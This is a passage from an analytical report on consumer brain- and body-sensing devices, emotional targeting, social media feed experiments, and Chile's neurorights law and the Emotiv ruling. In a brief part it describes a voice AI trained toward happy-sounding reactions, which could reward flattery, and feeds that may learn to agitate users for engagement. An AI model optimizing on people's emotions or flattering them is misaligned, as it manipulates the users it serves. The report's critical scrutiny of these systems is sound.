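| NextSense Smartbuds | EEG | Adapts sound during sleep and adjusts to the wearer over time | The company, which chose slow waves |
| Hume AI's voice interface | Voice | Adapts its replies; the company also trained it on people's reactions | Hume AI and the developer who builds on it |

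### Who sets the target

Neurable makes brain-sensing technology for headphones. According to Neurable's *Privacy Policy* (2024), its app gives wearers focus scores and suggestions such as when to take a break.

Emotiv sells EEG headsets and software that other people use to build applications, for purposes that include consumer research and workplace wellness. One developer might write a meditation coach, and another might test which advertisement holds attention. Both would use the same headset, so inspecting it would not reveal the application's objective.

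Sources disagree about whether to call the signals from Meta's wristband "neural". In a white paper on wrist EMG, Meta (2025) argues that the technology picks up muscle activity and no signals from the brain. Genser and colleagues describe the CTRL-labs wristband as capturing neural activity, and Meta sells its product as the Neural Band. Davis Wright Tremaine reports two uses in which the wearer gives commands to a machine. People in an early-access program can write WhatsApp messages by moving a finger on any surface, and Meta and Garmin have demonstrated the band with a car's infotainment system.

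Meta's privacy notice for its wrist devices gives the same purpose, controlling devices with gestures. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it might also want to know how a person's hand tenses in response to what they see. There is no evidence that Meta uses the band this way, but stating one purpose doesn't by itself rule out others.

InteraXon designed its Muse headband to change the wearer's mental state. The system uses sensor readings to detect signs that the mind is wandering, then uses audio to guide the wearer's attention back. The wearer chooses to meditate, but InteraXon decides which brain pattern counts as wandering.

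Among the brain-sensing products, Smartbuds come closest to optimizing. In its launch release, NextSense says the earbuds learn each wearer's patterns over time, which allows "nightly optimization". The company doesn't explain what the software adjusts or which number it tries to raise. The phrase could mean a personal volume setting or a program that runs experiments on the sleeper every night.

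The published evidence of benefit is thin. NextSense reports that the earbuds increased slow-wave activity in beta tests over 106 nights, but does not give the number of people or the size of the increase. Nearly half of the participants reported better or much better sleep. Athletech News repeats a company figure of up to 50% more slow-wave sleep among early users, which describes the best result rather than the typical one.

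NextSense may not always choose what its earbuds optimize for. In Tom's Guide's *‘It’s added an hour to my sleep’*, the company's chief executive, Jonathan Berent, calls the earbuds a platform and asks how many apps would like to use their "unique interface to the brain". If NextSense lets other companies write those apps, each app could have its own objective.

Hume AI, whose founder Alan Cowen led the study of facial expressions in 144 countries, makes a voice interface. The interface estimates emotional expression from a speaker's tone and uses the estimate to set the wording and delivery of its replies. When Hume AI launched it in 2024, the company told developers that it had used people's reactions to train the system to favor positive expressions such as happiness and satisfaction.

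That is the closest any of these products comes to using a body signal as the reward. The signal is ambiguous, as it was for the chatbot that researchers trained on a simulated user's mood, because a caller may sound happy after getting help or after hearing flattery. The developer's instructions also matter, since a warm, attentive voice can be used to comfort a caller or to sell them insurance.

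### What "improving the service" permits

Privacy policies show what companies reserve the right to do with signals. *How we keep your data safe* (Shure, 2025) says NextSense's policy is not to sell personal data and to leave data sharing off by default. The policy does allow the company to use customers' data to "optimize sleep and focus algorithms". NextSense may also use aggregated, anonymized data to improve its product design and "messaging", which presumably includes marketing.

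Neurable makes a more specific promise. It may personalize its marketing, but not using brainwave or focus data, and it collects raw EEG only from people who opt in. The marketing promise limits how Neurable uses data, which is rarer than a limit on sharing. These commitments are voluntary, as Neurable says it is still too small for state consumer privacy laws to apply. It offers customers privacy choices "as a courtesy" and reserves the right to change the policy at any time. It may also share de-identified data with other companies for any lawful business purpose.

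A former Chilean senator sued Emotiv over its handling of his brain data. Under EMOTIV's *Privacy Policy* (2025), EEG data "on its own" is not personal information, because it cannot identify anyone. The policy counts readings that the software derives from the EEG, such as performance metrics and facial expressions, as EEG data. Customers who accept the license agreement let the company use this data for research and to improve its services. Some apps let them opt out but then provide a more limited service. With the wearer's explicit consent, outside apps can receive a de-identified copy of the data.

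According to Emotiv's policy, when a customer deletes their account, the company destroys the link between the person and the recordings but may keep the recordings. According to the same policy, the company collects protected health information, which is identifiable by definition, when customers submit EEG data. These two descriptions seem hard to reconcile for the same recording.

Genser and colleagues dispute the claim that EEG cannot identify people, arguing that neural data is unique to a person if the recording is good enough. They concede that today's consumer databases are probably too small for anyone to identify users that way. The dispute hardly matters for optimization, because a program can learn from a million recordings with no names attached which sound keeps people in a session longest, then play that sound to every customer.

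All three policies let the company learn from its customers' signals to improve the product, but none defines improvement. For earbuds, improvement could mean deeper sleep, longer sessions or more renewals. NextSense charges $14.99 a month for replacement ear tips after the first three months, so it earns more from people who keep wearing the earbuds. That may be a good incentive, since people who sleep badly will probably stop wearing them, but NextSense's policy would permit tuning for either sleep or renewals.

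### The survey of 30 companies

The Neurorights Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for legal protection of the brain, published *Safeguarding Brain Data* in April 2024. Genser and colleagues searched online for companies selling brain-sensing products directly to consumers. They set out to exclude medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. They found 30 companies, including Emotiv, Neurable and the maker of Muse.

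Starting in August 2023, the team wrote to each company up to three times to ask for every document that customers must accept. Eleven companies replied. Two researchers coded each document separately, and a third settled disagreements. The team then compared the results with six data-protection instruments, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy act.

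It concluded that 29 of the 30 companies appear to have access to customers' neural data, with no meaningful limit on that access. Only 13 mentioned neural data in their documents. Fourteen explicitly let customers delete data, six mentioned encryption, and four mentioned trying to collect as little data as possible.

The figure of 29 describes what companies failed to rule out, not what they did. For example, the report states that 29 companies can transfer data to third parties, but this includes 20 whose policies allow it and nine whose policies are unclear. On sales, two companies implied that they sell data, four said that they don't, and 24 didn't address the matter. Counting silence as permission makes sense for assessing how customers are protected, but it doesn't show how many companies have sold a brain recording. Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only documents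 and make no claims about the companies' intentions.

Seventeen of the 30 companies (57%) had no policy that mentioned neural data. The report gives the share as 60%, a small error that others, including Davis Wright Tremaine, have often repeated.

A larger limitation is that the researchers coded access to information, data collection, sharing, user rights and security, but not what a company tunes its product to raise or lower. A headband maker could get full marks in all five areas while training its software to maximize how long people wear the headband.

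No later audit of comparable breadth appears to have replaced this one, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still cited its figures in 2026. In its own review of the market, the firm found no major provider that explicitly prohibits using its devices' outputs in decisions about employment, insurance or medical diagnosis.

### Evidence of emotional targeting

Affective targeting means choosing an advertisement or other item for someone because of how they seem to feel. The evidence that companies do this varies in strength.

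A shipped feature is the best evidence of what a company does with the signals, because outsiders can buy the product and test it. Smartbuds, Muse and Hume AI's interface all respond to an estimate of the user's state. None of them is an advertising system, and no company has announced a product that trains an advertising system on brain signals.

Company statements are weaker, partly because they depend on definitions. In *Can Smartbuds read my thoughts?*, Shure says that the earbuds cannot read thoughts, memories or emotions. Yet NextSense is developing a "relax" mode, which will need some estimate of how relaxed the wearer is. The statement is consistent with this mode if relaxation isn't an emotion, but a customer could easily take it to cover relaxation too.

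Leaked documents can show what a company says in private. In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* described an internal Facebook document about teenagers' moods, which the company had shared with an advertiser. According to the newspaper, Facebook claimed in the document that it could work out from posts and photos when young people felt stressed, defeated or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements.

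The document is good evidence that some Facebook employees expected an advertiser to care about teenagers' moods. It doesn't show that any teenager was shown an advertisement because of their mood. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had told advertisers when teenagers were feeling worthless. Meta has rejected her account. Records of which advertisements ran, and when, could settle the matter, but Meta has not published them.

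Patents can be mistaken for evidence that a company uses a technology. In January 2021 Spotify obtained a US patent on a method for inferring a listener's emotional state, age, gender and accent from speech, and recommending content to match. After criticism from digital-rights groups, Spotify said it had never put the technology into its products and had no plans to do so.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. The applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, but doesn't have to build it, sell it or show that customers want it. Firms also patent ideas to block competitors or to have something to bargain with in a dispute. Spotify's patent therefore proves that people at the company had worked out such a system on paper and that Spotify considered it worth the fees. It doesn't prove that Spotify analyzes anyone's voice or that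 the method would identify emotions accurately.

Patents on sensors reveal even less about targeting. Genser and colleagues cite a patent that Apple filed in 2023 for earbuds containing EEG electrodes. The patent is a sign of interest in the hardware, but it doesn't show whether a company would use such earbuds to monitor sleep or to choose songs.

The public record contains feedback loops that act on sleep and meditation, a voice system trained toward happy-sounding reactions, and disputed claims about advertising. It contains no documented case of a company training a recommender or an advertising system on brain signals. A company could start doing so without customers noticing, because the training would happen on its own computers.

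### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media feeds don't use brain or body sensors, but they are the largest deployed systems that pick content for individuals. Researchers have changed what feeds show and measured how people felt, so these experiments are the best available check on the simulations.

The most notorious experiment took place on Facebook in January 2012, when the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). It hid some of the posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some of the posts containing negative words from another. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

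People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). The study also measured only word use, which may not reflect feelings, since someone whose friends sound gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact.

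Facebook treated users' acceptance of its data policy as informed consent for a study, and the journal that published the study later issued an expression of concern about consent and the chance to opt out. Emotiv's license agreement relies on similar acceptance to let the company use EEG data for research.

A less noticed result was that users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A system that Facebook rewarded for how much people post could therefore learn to keep emotional posts in the feed, particularly positive ones, without measuring emotion.

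### What people click and what they want

Ranking by engagement does not always favor cheerful posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of filling a Twitter feed. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

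Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order. These are the differences between the engagement-based tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author seemed to express | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement-based tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted that the ranking would leave people happier and less angry, because they reasoned that companies keep the algorithms that bring users back. Happiness rose by 0.12 standard deviations, but anger, sadness and anxiety also rose.

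Twitter's own tests had shown that engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the service, which was the company's measure, but for political tweets it matched users' stated wishes less well. However, Milli and colleagues surveyed users about tweets outside the feed and did not change anyone's feed. People who scroll past most tweets may react less than people who have to answer questions about each one.

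The team also simulated a feed built from the tweets people said they wanted. It made readers happier and less angry. It was also less partisan, mostly because it left out posts from the other political side, but hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are in some ways a better target than clicks, but optimizing for them can still produce a feed that at least the user's political opponents would object to.

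*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the gap. The study compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), while posts that the algorithm promoted tended to run against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a second study the promoted posts matched Republicans' values very slightly.

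People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. The match was much weaker for replies, and slightly negative for Democrats, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post leads the algorithm to show users more posts like it, but they have not tested this in an experiment.

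### Changing the feed and measuring feelings

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's X feeds without the company's cooperation. *Science* published their study in November 2025. They recruited 1,256 X users in the United States during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension. The extension left each feed unaltered for three days, then reordered it for a week. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight.

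In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra ones. Short surveys in the feed asked how people felt at that moment, and another survey followed the day after the study. All the figures below are differences from a control group, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
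|---|---|---|
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two points out of 100 in the last row to about three years of change in Americans' hostility toward the other party. Two points can equal three years of change because hostility has grown slowly. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so most were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

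This is much stronger evidence than the Facebook study that an automatic change in what people see can shift an inner state. It also provides a measured effect on real users, which the simulations lacked. The simulations also left open whether agitated people are worth more to the system, and the results on that are less clear. With extra hostile posts, people liked 5.46% of posts, compared with 4.48% in the control group, and reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52%. With fewer hostile posts, both rates were lower than in the control group. None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither was any difference in time spent on X.

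The two-state feed from the theory section earned a large reward for agitating its user. On X, the gain from agitation might be small or absent, and Piccardi and colleagues think even a larger study would find little. Engagement ranking may still select infuriating posts because people react to them in whatever state they are already in. These experiments support that possibility much better than they support a different problem, in which the system makes people angry because angry people click more.

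### What a body signal would add

The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the study. The change in warmth toward the other party remained, but it is unknown whether it lasted longer. Milli and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that, weeks or months after they began, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties.

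A sensor would pick up only part of this. If X rewarded its feed for slowing users' pulses, the reward might reflect the brief anger after a hostile post, but not the attitude that outlasted it. A company that wanted to protect users' opinions of each other would still have to ask users about them.

Sensors have one large advantage over surveys: people don't have to answer any questions. Participants in the X experiment each completed about a dozen emotion surveys in ten days, and a watch can take more readings than that in a minute. Platforms rely on engagement partly because survey answers are scarce, though according to Milli and colleagues, many already use surveys about individual posts in their rankings, and some have found that this helps keep users. Body signals could let companies train on feelings at the same scale as they now train on clicks.

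Whether users would gain from that depends on what the company rewards. A feed trained to lower anger could do some good. But the signals that watches measure most easily reflect arousal, and in Milli's study, tweets selected for engagement made people both angrier and happier. A feed trained to raise users' pulse could be rewarded for either reaction.

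## A national case: the neurorights proposal and its test in Chile

Privacy policies leave sellers of brain-sensing headsets largely free to choose what their products optimize for. Neurorights campaigners want constitutions and treaties to set limits instead. Chile has gone furthest. In 2021 it became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, the headset company whose license agreement lets it use customers' EEG for research.

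### Two proposals from 2017

In April 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. That November the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and more than 20 colleagues published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* in the journal *Nature*. Their priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation (technology that improves mental abilities), and bias. They wanted treaties to protect agency and identity through "neurorights", and they wanted to require companies to get explicit permission before sharing anyone's neural data. Yuste's campaign, now the Neurorights Foundation, later turned the priorities into five rights.

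| Right | Proposed by | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Both | Control over access to brain data |
| Cognitive liberty | Ienca and Andorno | The freedom to use technology that alters one's mental states, or to refuse it |
| Mental integrity | Ienca and Andorno | The mind, against harmful manipulation of neural signals without consent |
| Psychological continuity | Ienca and Andorno | Personality and identity, against changes without consent |
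| Personal identity | Yuste's campaign | The sense of self, against disruption by technology |
| Free will | Yuste's campaign | Control over one's decisions, against hidden manipulation by neurotechnology |
| Fair access to augmentation | Yuste's campaign | Equal chances to use technology that improves mental abilities |
| Protection from bias | Yuste's campaign | Fair treatment by algorithms |

Mental privacy, the only right on both lists, concerns who may see the data. Several of the other rights concern what technology does to a person, which is closer to the problem of a system that optimizes on an inner state, but they are defined narrowly. Ienca and Andorno count something as a threat to mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, happens without informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. A headset app that learns to agitate its viewer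 works through the eyes and ears, so even if it causes harm, it probably doesn't manipulate neural signals directly.

The campaign's right to free will is broader. It might protect someone whose earbuds secretly used EEG to pick persuasive advertisements, but it would not protect the user of a feed that achieved the same effect by learning from clicks.

### Whether new rights are needed

Most democratic constitutions already protect privacy and personal integrity, and critics see no reason to add to them. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) argue in *Neuroderechos en Chile* that a machine that could read thoughts would threaten the existing right to privacy without creating a new right, just as inventing a new weapon doesn't change what the right to life means.

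The analogy also supports the other side a little. States have signed treaties banning particular weapons because a general right to life doesn't specify which weapons armies must give up. But those treaties set specific rules rather than create new human rights, so the analogy supports detailed statutes on neurotechnology more than it supports another constitutional clause.

Ienca and Andorno had a better precedent in genetics. General privacy rights already existed when UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997, but governments still thought more specific protections worthwhile. Ienca and Andorno also argue that people can usually choose what to say or write but cannot filter what a recording of their brain contains.

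The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz rejected the campaign's proposal outright in *Novel Neurorights* (2022). Bublitz argues that none of the five rights meets the standards scholars apply to proposed human rights, and that adding rights too freely devalues existing ones. Bublitz would instead develop existing rights to deal with new technology. Belisario and colleagues also quote Bublitz's warning against confusing expertise in neuroscience with expertise in regulation, which is plainly aimed at Yuste. The warning is fair about who should draft a constitution, but it doesn't show that the draft is wrong, and it doesn't apply to Andorno, who is a lawyer.

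Vagueness is a more practical problem. Chilean lawmakers had trouble defining "mind" and "thoughts", and "free will" is even harder to define because philosophers disagree about whether anyone has it. Supporters can reply that constitutions have always used broad words such as "dignity" and left courts to work out their meaning case by case, but this reply holds only if courts do the same for the new terms.

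Other critics doubt that brain data deserves a category of its own. The Spanish legal philosopher Pablo de Lora asks in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos* (November 2026) why neural data causes such concern, and whether it can identify an individual as DNA does. Genser and colleagues, who surveyed 30 companies for the Neurorights Foundation, would answer that a good enough recording can. However, a company can optimize a product without knowing whose recordings it uses.

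The Chilean scholar Pablo López Silva objects to the focus on the brain. As Belisario and colleagues summarize his argument, neurorights rest on a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of crediting a part with what belongs to the whole. He argues that the law should protect people because emotions and freedom belong to them rather than to their brains.

The social media experiments support this objection. A browser extension changed how angry X users felt without measuring their brain activity, so a right that covered only neurotechnology would not have applied to it. In a 2026 interview with La Prensa, *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, Yuste says a legal framework for mental privacy is indispensable. He may be right about privacy, but many methods of manipulation don't involve a brain sensor.

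The critics' argument that existing rights are enough also has a weakness. Those rights may be broad enough as written, but courts have rarely had to decide whether influencing someone's mood violates their mental integrity or freedom of thought, so there is not yet a line of cases showing that a new right is unnecessary.

### What the amendment added

Guido Girardi, a physician who was then a senator, began working with Yuste in 2019. In October 2020 he and four other senators proposed a constitutional amendment based on Yuste's ideas. According to Belisario and colleagues, the senators first hoped to add all five of the campaign's rights to the constitution. The difficulty of defining the mind led to a much more modest text, which doesn't mention neurorights.

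The Senate approved the details of the amendment by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the proposal by 143 to none, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues take this near-unanimity as a sign that Congress never seriously debated it. The legislative history kept by BCN, the library of Chile's Congress, lists two committee reports and two floor debates in the Senate alone. So lawmakers did discuss the text, but judging by the votes, few pressed the objections.

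The result was Law 21.383, which the government published on October 25, 2021. It adds a paragraph to article 19, number 1, of the constitution, which already guaranteed the right to life and to physical and psychic (mental) integrity. The paragraph has four parts:

1. Scientific and technological development must serve people.
2. It must respect life and people's physical and psychic integrity.
3. A statute must set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using it on people.
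4. That statute must give special protection to brain activity and to the information derived from it.

The first two parts apply to any technology, so in principle they cover a feed that learns to agitate its users from clicks alone as well as a headset that does so from EEG. Belisario and colleagues consider these two parts redundant, because a 2006 law on biomedical research (Law 20.120) already required researchers to respect fundamental rights, and the constitution already protected privacy and personal data. They add, citing López Silva and Madrid (2022), that a redundant rule could leave judges unsure how it relates to the older ones.

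The third part matters most for the question of influence because it requires Congress to regulate how anyone uses technology on people, not just who may hold their data. A statute under this clause could forbid a company from training a product to raise its customers' arousal, but the clause doesn't forbid anything by itself.

The fourth part singles out the brain. An EEG recording gets special protection, while a pulse or a tone of voice gets only the general protection of the earlier clauses. The phrase "information derived from it" easily covers a score that software computes from EEG, but it has no obvious limit. Taken literally, it would also cover anything a person types, since typing starts in the brain, though the drafters can hardly have meant that.

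Congress left the practical questions to later legislation. *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, a 2026 Stanford Law School analysis, lists several, including which institution should supervise information derived from brain activity, what remedies people have, and how the law should treat consumer devices with no medical purpose. Congress had answered none of these by the time a court had to apply the amendment.

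### The headset and the missing recordings

The case began when Girardi ordered an Insight, a wireless EEG headset, from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company. The headset arrived on March 21, 2022. It records raw EEG, and Emotiv's software turns the signals into readings of states such as excitement, relaxation and stress. The software can also detect facial expressions and let the wearer give simple commands, such as push or pull.

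Following the instructions, Girardi created an account in Emotiv's cloud and accepted the company's terms, then installed its software on his computer and accepted them again. The free license did not let him export or import any record of his brain data. According to SCJN's *Rol N° 105.065-2023 GIRARDI/EMOTIV INC* (2025), a case summary on the website of Mexico's Supreme Court, he decided not to pay for the "PRO" version and began recording anyway. Emotiv stored all the recordings in its cloud, and Girardi could not take a copy even though he had bought the headset.

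Emotiv also kept users' data for scientific and historical purposes. Girardi filed a *recurso de protección*, a court action for people who say that someone is violating or threatening their constitutional rights. He warned that others could hack his neural data, use it for surveillance or sell it without permission. He asked the court to make Emotiv delete his data and rewrite its privacy policy, and to stop sales of the Insight in Chile until it did.

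Emotiv replied that the Insight was noninvasive and not a medical device, that its terms were detailed, and that it had asked for express consent to process both personal data and brain data. It said users could withdraw that consent at any time. It also said it anonymized and encrypted any data it used for research and stored it separately from other information. It argued that this turned the recordings into statistical data, which privacy law doesn't protect, and that Girardi had not shown any actual harm.

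The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Girardi's action in May 2023. On August 9 the Supreme Court overturned that decision in case 105065-2023. It found violations of the constitutional guarantees of physical and psychic integrity (article 19, number 1) and privacy (article 19, number 4).

The court gave two reasons for this. First, Emotiv was selling the Insight without all the necessary authorizations, and the health authorities had never evaluated it. Second, the court applied Law 20.120, the law on biomedical research, which requires detailed informed consent and sets up ethical oversight of research on people. A customer's click on general terms of service was therefore not enough to allow research on their neural data. Emotiv relied on having anonymized the data, but it still needed consent.

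Accounts of the ruling differ on what was being commercialized. Stanford Law School, citing the judiciary's official summary, writes that the court objected to the "commercialization and storage" of Girardi's brain data. Belisario and colleagues write that the commercialization at issue was of the headset. The difference matters because Girardi described unauthorized sale of his data as a risk, so the case shouldn't count as proof that Emotiv sold anyone's recordings.

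The court ordered Emotiv to delete, without further procedure, everything it had stored in connection with Girardi's use of the headset. It also told the Instituto de Salud Pública (ISP), Chile's public health agency, and the customs service to use their powers to make sure the device and its handling of data complied with the law. The court neither banned the Insight nor ordered Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy.

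### A ruling about data

Girardi's complaint concerned stored recordings, and the ruling dealt with data handling and official approval. The court did not decide whether or how far a company may influence a customer's mind.

Oddly, the court still found a violation of psychic integrity, the right that seems best suited to a case about manipulation. A future claimant could argue that if keeping someone's recordings can violate that right, using them to agitate the person surely could too. But the court did not explain how storage had harmed or threatened Girardi's psyche, so a later court would have no test for deciding when an influence goes too far. Belisario and colleagues criticize the ruling for leaving unclear which right was violated and how.

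They would have preferred a ruling based on Chile's 1999 data-protection law (Law 19.628), which already lets people have their data deleted. The court never decided whether brain activity counts as personal data under that law, or as sensitive data, which gets stronger protection. Ordinary data law would probably have been enough for a man who wanted his recordings deleted, but it would have been little help to someone whose complaint was about what a device had done to their mood.

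A deletion order also applies only to data a company has kept, so the order Girardi won would not have stopped a headset that did all its learning on the device.

The court's reasoning on consent could apply more broadly than its order. A company that tunes a product on its customers' EEG is doing something much like research on them, even if it calls the work "improving the service". If Chilean courts treated such tuning as research under Law 20.120, a company would need separate, informed consent before optimizing on anyone's brain signals. The Supreme Court did not hold this, and Belisario and colleagues note that it didn't explain how a law on biomedical research applies to a company like Emotiv.

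They also regard the case as staged, because Girardi was a physician and experienced politician who knew what he was buying, and his lawsuit drew attention to a bill he had helped write. All of this is true, and campaigners often choose plaintiffs this way. It is a good reason not to treat Girardi as a typical customer, but it has little bearing on whether Emotiv's terms were lawful, since other buyers accept such terms without his training or his lawyers.

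### The health agency's answer

In 2024 the ISP finished its court-ordered evaluation of the Insight. Under Chile's rules on medical products, the agency asked whether the maker intended the device for medical use, not whether it recorded brain activity. Emotiv presented the Insight as a product for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment, so the ISP concluded that it was not a medical device and fell outside the agency's ordinary jurisdiction.

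The court had faulted the headset partly because no health authority had evaluated it, but the health authority then decided that such headsets were not its responsibility. Belisario and colleagues point out that the ruling contradicted the ISP's official position from the start and gave no legal basis for the agency's new role. The pending neurorights bill would have supplied one, but Congress hadn't passed it.

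Girardi was the only customer who obtained an order to delete his data. Emotiv's policy still lets it keep unlinked recordings from deleted accounts.

### Scores in a gray zone

The ruling did not settle how the law should treat the scores that the Insight's software computes from EEG, such as the readings of stress and excitement. The court ordered Emotiv to delete all the stored information, which on a natural reading includes any scores in Girardi's account. But Stanford Law School finds nothing in the official materials that fully specifies how the law should classify and govern scores, profiles and other inferences that software produces later, and calls this a gray zone.

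An employer's wellness app might compute a stress score from EEG headset data. The constitution's phrase about derived information seems to cover that score, but the ISP has no ordinary jurisdiction over the app unless its maker intends a medical use. An employee who objected could go to court afterward, as Girardi did, but no regulator is clearly responsible for checking the app before it goes on sale.

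A Stanford Law School analysis argues that a court's remedy in a single dispute is no substitute for a regulator with clear rules. It takes seriously the reply that Chile's constitution is already broad enough, because Congress chose a broad phrase on purpose and the Emotiv case showed that courts will enforce it. It also grants some commentators' point that ordinary privacy law could have produced much of the same result.

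That seems right, so the gap is due less to the wording than to the institutions behind it. For signals from outside the brain, the wording is also a problem, because a stress score computed from pulse, voice or typing speed is not obviously "derived from" brain activity. Such a score may still describe the same inner state as one computed from brain signals, and lead an employer to the same decision.

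Stanford Law School asks how to govern inferred information. Governing a system's objective goes a step further. Even a regulator with full authority over stress scores might check only that they were accurate and that the company stored them securely, and ignore an app that learned to keep the score high.

### Two statutes still to come

Bill 13.828-19, on neurorights, mental integrity and neurotechnology research, is supposed to provide the statute that the amendment calls for. Senators introduced it in 2020. A clause in their original draft would have banned any device meant to access or manipulate neural activity if the device could damage a person's psychological continuity or reduce their autonomy. Such a clause would limit what a system may do to its user, whatever the user's data rights. It would be hard to enforce without a definition of autonomy, and it might not cover a system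 that relied on pulse or voice instead of neural activity.

According to its critics, most of the bill relies on strict and specific informed consent. It would also bring neuroscience and neurotechnology under Law 20.120, the biomedical research law that the Supreme Court applied to Emotiv. Requiring consent creates difficulties in medicine. Belisario and colleagues report that doctors and researchers object that the definition of neurotechnology is so broad it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation, and the brain monitoring that anesthetists use during surgery. Stroke patients often can't consent to anything. In some cases, neither can patients who might be able to communicate only through a brain-computer interface, and a ban would leave them isolated.

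López Silva raises a different problem with consent. If a person validly consents to a procedure that alters the brain and it causes serious psychological harm, a law built on consent does little to help them. Consumer products raise a milder version of this problem. A customer can agree to let a headset adapt its music to their EEG without being able to know what the software will learn to do after a year of use.

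The bill has moved slowly. It had already passed the Senate when Belisario and colleagues, in their article accepted in July 2025, said they thought it unlikely to be revived. But in April 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was holding hearings on it, with Yuste among the experts due to speak. There is no sign of a further vote since then.

Chile's general data-protection law, Law 21.719, is also unfinished. Congress passed it in 2024, and it brings Chilean rules closer to Europe's and creates an agency to enforce them. It was due to take effect in December 2026. In October a Senate committee unanimously backed the idea of a one-year delay that would leave the law's substantive duties unchanged and expand the agency's council from three members to five (Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026)). 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reports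 that Congress settled on October 15, 2027, partly because the agency did not yet exist. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported on November 19 that the Chamber's approval left the postponement ready to become law. The postponement bill also provides for appointing the council early, and the government hopes the agency will publish guidance before the new date.

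Belisario and colleagues think rules on neural data belong in this general law, not in a special one on neurorights. An official body would then be responsible for brain recordings and perhaps for the scores computed from them. This would help less against optimization, which can use anonymous recordings, because data-protection laws generally don't cover data that nobody can link to a person. Emotiv has already argued in court that its research data is of that kind.

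Some Chileans want rules based on a technology's effects instead. In *Neuroprotección*, the child psychiatrist Elías Arab (2026) argues that Chilean technology policy lacks an explicit principle that protects the developing brain from designs that exploit its weaknesses. Arab proposes a mandatory impact assessment for any digital technology that the state provides to children and adolescents. The main concern is social media and AI, which need no EEG. The assessment would examine the question that the Emotiv ruling left open, but only for products the state provides.

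Other jurisdictions have followed Chile's example, mostly by listing protected interests. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added neurorights to its constitution in 2023. Argentina's bill *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025) would protect mental privacy, mental identity and cognitive liberty by regulating technology that can record, interpret, stimulate or alter neural signals.

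## Reading the statutes: US state laws on neural data

Between April 2024 and June 2025, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut each added neural data to an existing privacy statute, so that statute's duties, exceptions and enforcer apply to neural data too. Chile had instead put brain activity into its constitution and left the details for later. In May 2026 Vermont came closer to Chile's approach, listing rights without details.

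The bills met little resistance. According to the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, a briefing note for lawmakers, Colorado's passed by 61 votes to 1 and 34 to 0, and California's by 76 to 0 and 38 to 0. In Montana, one senator voted no. Seventeen legislators voted against Connecticut's bill, but it also covered lottery licenses, sports betting and connected cars, so they may have been objecting to those parts rather than to the neural data provisions.

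### The five acts side by side

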